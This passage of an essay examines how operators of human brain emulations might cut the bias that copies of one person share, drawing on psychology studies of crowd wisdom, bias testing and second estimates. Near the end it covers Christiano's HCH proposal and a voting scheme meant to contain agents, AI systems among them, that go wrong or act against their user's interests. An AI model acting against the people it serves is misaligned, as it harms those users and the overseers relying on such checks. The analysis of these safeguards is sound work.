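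With enough new questions, a careful operator could probably find training that worked much better on one emulation than anything in the human studies. The fourth premise therefore supports the argument only weakly where the answers are known or soon will be. Its support is stronger for rare, important judgements, such as whether a new procedure could start an epidemic, because the operator can test copies only on questions that are easier to check and has to hope that the training carries over. Human experiments so far give little reason to count on that.

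Developing training in this way also raises a serious ethical objection. Shulman proposes altering the emulation's software as well as its education, and he expects most of the altered copies to be cognitively impaired or mentally ill. If emulations can suffer, the operator would be creating thousands of people, harming many and deleting nearly all of them to improve a teaching method.

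## Choosing whom to copy and making copies differ

Training takes the original as given, but an operator can also copy more than one person. Suppose the operator picks several people at random, runs a great many copies of each, and averages the answers so that each person counts equally. If the copies' noise is independent it averages out, and each further person cancels some of the personal bias. With K originals, the expected squared error is

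μ² + τ²/K

The table uses the same invented values as before, with μ² at 1 and τ² at 2. The last column assumes that the originals' personal biases correlate at 0.5, as they might if the operator chose them all for the same job.

| Number of originals | Unrelated personal biases | Biases correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 2 | 2.5 |
| Five | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Ten | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 |

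If the originals are unrelated, copying two people instead of one removes half of the loss from copying, and copying five removes four fifths, so an operator doesn't need a thousand originals. If the originals are all accountants with similar habits, most of the loss remains however many of them the operator copies. An accountant and an engineer with unrelated biases would do slightly better (2) than ten such accountants (2.1), provided both could answer the question. Hanson expects employers to select for much the same qualities, which would bring real firms' results closer to those in the last column.

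The originals must also have equal weight. If a firm runs 900 copies of one person and 100 of another and gives every copy one vote, the first person's bias dominates and the expected squared error is 2.64, compared with 2 if the two people were weighted equally.

An operator who knows what people want can do better than choosing at random. In the earlier example, each person's estimate was off by ten weeks in the direction that person preferred. Two people chosen at random have the same preference half the time, so their average has an expected squared error of 50. If the operator instead chooses a manager who wants a low figure and an engineer who wants a high one, their errors cancel exactly.

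### More people to trust

Each additional original is another person who might abuse the position. If 2 per cent of candidates who pass every test are still untrustworthy, the chance that at least one of ten originals is untrustworthy is about 18 per cent. If any copy acting alone could release a dangerous virus, ten originals are much riskier than one.

Joint decisions, by contrast, become safer with more originals. If harm requires a majority of the originals to be untrustworthy, the chance is 2 per cent with one original and about one in 80 million with ten. The second figure is far too optimistic, because ten people who passed the same tests might share a fault that the tests can't detect, but the risk is still lower than with one. An operator might therefore let ten originals decide whether a dangerous experiment should go ahead, and give only one of them access to the laboratory.

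Ten originals also need ten sets of loyalty tests, ten track records and ten courses of training. This is more work than one original requires, but very little for a workforce of a million.

### Copying a less biased person

A single original can match a crowd if that person's lasting error is small. Suppose the common bias is +1 and personal biases follow a bell curve with a variance of 2. The lowest squared error an unlimited crowd of strangers can reach is 1, and anyone whose personal bias lies between −2 and 0 has a lasting squared error below that. About 42 per cent of people fall in this range. The average for a random original is still 3, because some of the other 58 per cent are much worse.

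The operator has to identify good candidates, and the available tests are not very good at this. Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), in *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, reviewed 108 studies that measured biases in individuals. Only two tested people twice, and their overconfidence scores on the two tests correlated at 0.47 in one study and 0.54 in the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer among 100 candidates would score about 2.5 standard deviations better than average on the first test but only about 1.25 better on a second.

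Tests for the other two biases are worse or missing. Berthet and de Gardelle found only single-question tests of myside bias and proportion dominance, and a one-question test can't be checked for internal consistency. Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of one's own opinions, is close to motivated reasoning. Proportion dominance, in which people would rather save ten lives out of ten than ten out of a hundred, is related to scope insensitivity. Tests of confirmation bias look better, with a retest correlation of 0.75 in one study. Once the candidates are emulations, the operator could give each of them thousands of questions, spread over fresh copies, and measure their biases much more precisely.

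### Whether resistance to one bias carries over

Even a perfect test of overconfidence would be of limited use if people who resist overconfidence are no better at resisting other biases. Stango and Zinman compared 17 biases in the 845 Americans they had tested twice. The median person showed ten of them, about 95% showed at least six, and nobody showed all 17. The average correlation between two biases was 0.13, or 0.25 for theoretically related biases, such as the three kinds of overconfidence.

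These correlations are too small to help much. Someone 2.5 standard deviations better than average on one bias has about a 63 per cent chance of being better than average on another if the correlation is 0.13, and about a 74 per cent chance if it is 0.25. For a person chosen at random, the chance is 50 per cent.

Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov reached a similar result in *Individual differences in cognitive biases* after testing 243 undergraduates for seven biases, including overconfidence and the sunk cost effect. Correlations between the biases were below 0.25, and they concluded that most of what the tests reliably measured was specific to each bias.

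Other researchers find more evidence of a general ability behind rationality. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people and found a common ability behind some, but not all, of their rationality tests. It correlated with general intelligence at 0.54. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports a study suggesting that irrationality might be little more than another measure of low intelligence. Berthet, Autissier and de Gardelle, in *Individual differences in decision-making*, take a position in between, having found that two factors fitted their ten tasks better than one. They call these factors "mindware gaps" (roughly, lacking a useful rule of reasoning) and "contaminated mindware" (roughly, having a misleading one).

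These findings conflict less than they seem to. A statistical factor captures only what several tests have in common, so two factors can correlate strongly even when the individual tests hardly do. An employer who wants generally better reasoning should probably copy someone clever, but one who needs to prevent a particular mistake has to test for it. In Stango and Zinman's data, people with better cognitive skills showed less of most biases but more loss aversion, and the correlation averaged only −0.25. Cleverness may be least useful against motivated reasoning, since some studies Mercier cites found that the best reasoners were the most biased.

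The low correlations do make it more useful to have several originals. If one person is overconfident but good with scale and another is the reverse, each can catch mistakes the other misses. The operator can also assign each to the work that suits them.

### Giving copies different facts and roles

Sometimes only one suitable original exists, for example because only one person understands a rare disease. The operator then has to make that person's copies disagree. Suppose half the variance of personal bias comes from the facts the original happened to learn and half from habits of judgement. If each copy learned an unrelated set of facts, the half that comes from facts would average out and the expected squared error would fall from 3 to 2, the same drop as from adding a second original. The copies can't forget what they already know, so the operator would have to start them from a state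 saved before the original learned those facts.

Different roles are easier to arrange. In the earlier example of the broken machine, five copies who all suspected the valve had a 23 per cent chance of finding the log file that proved the software was at fault. The operator could order two of them to look for evidence against the software. They might do it half-heartedly, but if each has even a 25 per cent chance of finding the file, instead of the 50 per cent chance of someone who believes the software is at fault, the group's chance rises to 52 per cent.

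Even misleading information can improve a crowd's estimate. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* describes four experiments with 1,362 adults that used anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the person has just considered. In these experiments, a crowd's average became more accurate when half of its members started from a small number and half from a large one.

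This might work on copies too, because an anchor can shift the error they share. Suppose the truth is 100, every copy would say 60, and an anchor pulls each estimate 30 per cent of the way towards itself. Copies who see 20 will say 48 and copies who see 180 will say 96, for an average of 72. But if the operator chose anchors of 20 and 60, the average would fall to 54. The operator needs some idea of where the truth lies, and may have none on a question like the safety of the biologist's procedure.

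### Asking for a second estimate

Another approach is to make people argue with themselves. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 students in Basel for the dates of 40 historical events. About half of the students then had to assume that each of their answers was wrong, think of reasons why, use those reasons to decide whether it was too early or too late, and give a new date. The rest answered again without these instructions.

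| Source of the second estimate | Fall in error from averaging, in percentage points | How often the two estimates fell on either side of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, answering again | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| Same person, on opposite assumptions | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| A different person | 7.1 | 17.6% |

The second estimate can be worse than the first and still improve the average. If the truth is 100 and the first estimate is 110, any second estimate between 70 and 110 brings the average closer to the truth. A second estimate of 75 is off by 25, but averaging it with 110 gives 92.5, which is off by 7.5.

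Arguing with oneself improved accuracy more than half as much as asking somebody else, but it made 12 of the 50 students who did it less accurate. Some of that was probably luck, but an operator who had copied one of those 12 might find that the instruction to argue with oneself made every copy worse, and should test it first. Skilled originals may need such an instruction more than others do. In Fiechter and Kornell's asterisk experiments, mentioned earlier and reported in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, practice made the same person's answers too similar for plain repetition to help.

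Once the operator has two estimates, averaging them is better than letting a copy choose between them. In Herzog and Hertwig's later review, people picked the better of their own two estimates more than half the time, but not often enough to do better than averaging.

### Answering as someone else

In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) told people to estimate a quantity, then estimate it again as someone they often disagreed with would. In five experiments with 6,425 adults, the average of the two estimates was more accurate than when people simply guessed again. The researchers write in their Behavioral Scientist essay, *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, that people did no better by imagining a friend they usually agreed with than by guessing again.

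The method failed when the right answer lay near one end of the scale. One question was what percentage of American adults own a mobile phone, and the answer was 95. Suppose someone first guesses 90 and then imagines that a contrary friend would guess 40. Averaging the two gives 65, which increases the error from 5 points to 30.

Researchers dispute whether the method helps in general. *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, a commentary that reanalysed the data, argues that the benefit was illusory because the original analysis did not allow the instruction's effect to vary between questions. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* addressed the dispute with three more experiments involving 2,884 people. The instruction helped on difficult questions but did harm on easier ones.

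The operator still needs to know which questions are difficult. An overconfident original will think too many of them are easy, and so will every copy. Copies asked to imagine a friend who often disagrees with them would also all remember the same friend and misunderstand the friend's views in the same way. The operator could ask each copy to imagine a different acquaintance, but the copies would still rely on one person's opinion of those acquaintances.

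The wording of the request for a second estimate also affects how often averaging helps. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies with 8,465 people. In most of them, people estimated things such as the percentage of survey participants who preferred politics to sports, then gave a second, different estimate. Some were first asked whether their original estimate was too high or too low. In the first study, the average of the two estimates beat the first one 51.1 per cent of the time without this question and 46.5 per cent of the time with it. When people predicted basketball results, the figures were 54.8 and 50.4 per cent.

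Gaertig and Simmons explain this by the direction people moved. People who simply guessed again tended to move back towards the middle of the scale, which usually helped because about three quarters of first guesses had been too extreme. People who had to choose a direction were more likely to move further out. Having to choose therefore helped when the right answer was extreme, whereas imagining a contrary friend does harm in those cases. Herzog and Hertwig also asked people to choose a direction, but only after thinking of reasons, which may be why their students still gained.

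Such instructions may also not help when given to a whole crowd. *From inner diversity to outer crowds*, a preprint that reanalyses earlier experiments, compares the average of a crowd's ordinary estimates with the average of its estimates under various instructions. Arguing from opposite assumptions made the crowd less accurate, and imagining someone who disagreed made no difference on average. Crowds that mixed several instructions did no better than crowds that used the best single one. These results do not contradict the experiments on individuals, because the preprint compares the two sets of estimates instead of averaging them together. They do suggest that an operator should keep the copies' ordinary answers in the average.

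None of these instructions has as good a record as asking another person. They are worth using when there is nobody else to ask, and the operator can test them on copies using questions with known answers.

### Letting copies live apart

Copies that live separately will also come to differ, but slowly. By the earlier estimate of how fast their biases diverge, the average of many copies that had lived apart for three years would have an expected squared error of about 2.28. After five years it would be about 2, which the operator could achieve on the first day by copying a second person. Emulations that run a thousand times faster than a human brain would live through five years in less than two days, so the operator would mainly need computing power.

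Shulman's constant restarts would prevent this kind of change, but they would preserve overconfidence along with loyalty. If one copy in a thousand would turn against its employer during five years of independent life, 10,000 copies would include about ten traitors. A police force could probably cope with ten, since human police forces cope with worse, but ten might be too many for a laboratory full of dangerous viruses.

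The operator can get some of the benefit of both by having ten copies of one person live apart for five years, in different jobs and among different people. The operator then tests each copy, saves its state, and starts all later short-lived copies from the ten saved states. The expected squared error is about 2.1, compared with 3 for copies of the original state. Values can drift during the five years but not after the states are saved, and the operator has only ten states to examine.

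Someone has to decide which of the ten copies have changed for the worse, and that person should not be a copy of the original. If one copy concluded that the biologist's procedure was dangerous, a copy that still believed in the procedure might see this as disloyalty, even though the five years were meant to produce this kind of correction. An examiner who restarted every copy that had changed its mind would remove most of the useful disagreement.

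### A person who consults copies of himself

One proposal from AI safety research uses only copies of a single person. In 2016, Paul Christiano described a man called Hugh who answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine answers every question as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and considered it his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement. He meant for an AI system to approximate it, but anyone with an emulation of Hugh could run a limited version directly.

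If Hugh's answer depends on a chain of consultations with ten copies, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. Christiano suggested reducing such failures by voting. Three agents discuss what to do, each propose an action, and vote for every proposal they approve of. The group then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If good agents can always recognise a good proposal, the group fails only when at least two of the three have gone wrong. If each agent independently goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, this happens about 0.03 per cent of the time.

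The improvement from 1 to 0.03 per cent depends on how the agents fail. Christiano's model treats a bad agent as an unlucky draw and assumes that all the others would behave well on any question. Random slips by copies fit this model reasonably well. The method also needs agents of similar ability, so that a clever bad one can't outwit the others, and it needs them to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. Copies of Hugh would easily meet both requirements.

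Shared biases don't fit the model because, as with the majority votes described earlier, voting makes a wrong answer more likely on any question that misleads most of the copies. Christiano sets aside failures that depend on the particular question as a separate problem, and he is mainly concerned with agents that act against their user's interests, not ordinary human error. The obvious way to address Hugh's biases is to let him consult copies of other people as well.

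A later variant of the idea would build each Hugh from a slightly different guess about his personality, to reflect the AI system's uncertainty about him. These versions would disagree mostly on matters where the system is unsure what Hugh is like. If Hugh is overconfident and the system is certain of it, every version will be overconfident too.

Copies of an AI system designed from scratch also start with the same errors. The 2026 study *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that even nine separate AI judges were worth only about two independent ones. By the same measure, unlimited copies of two unrelated people would be worth three independent judges, given the invented variances used here.
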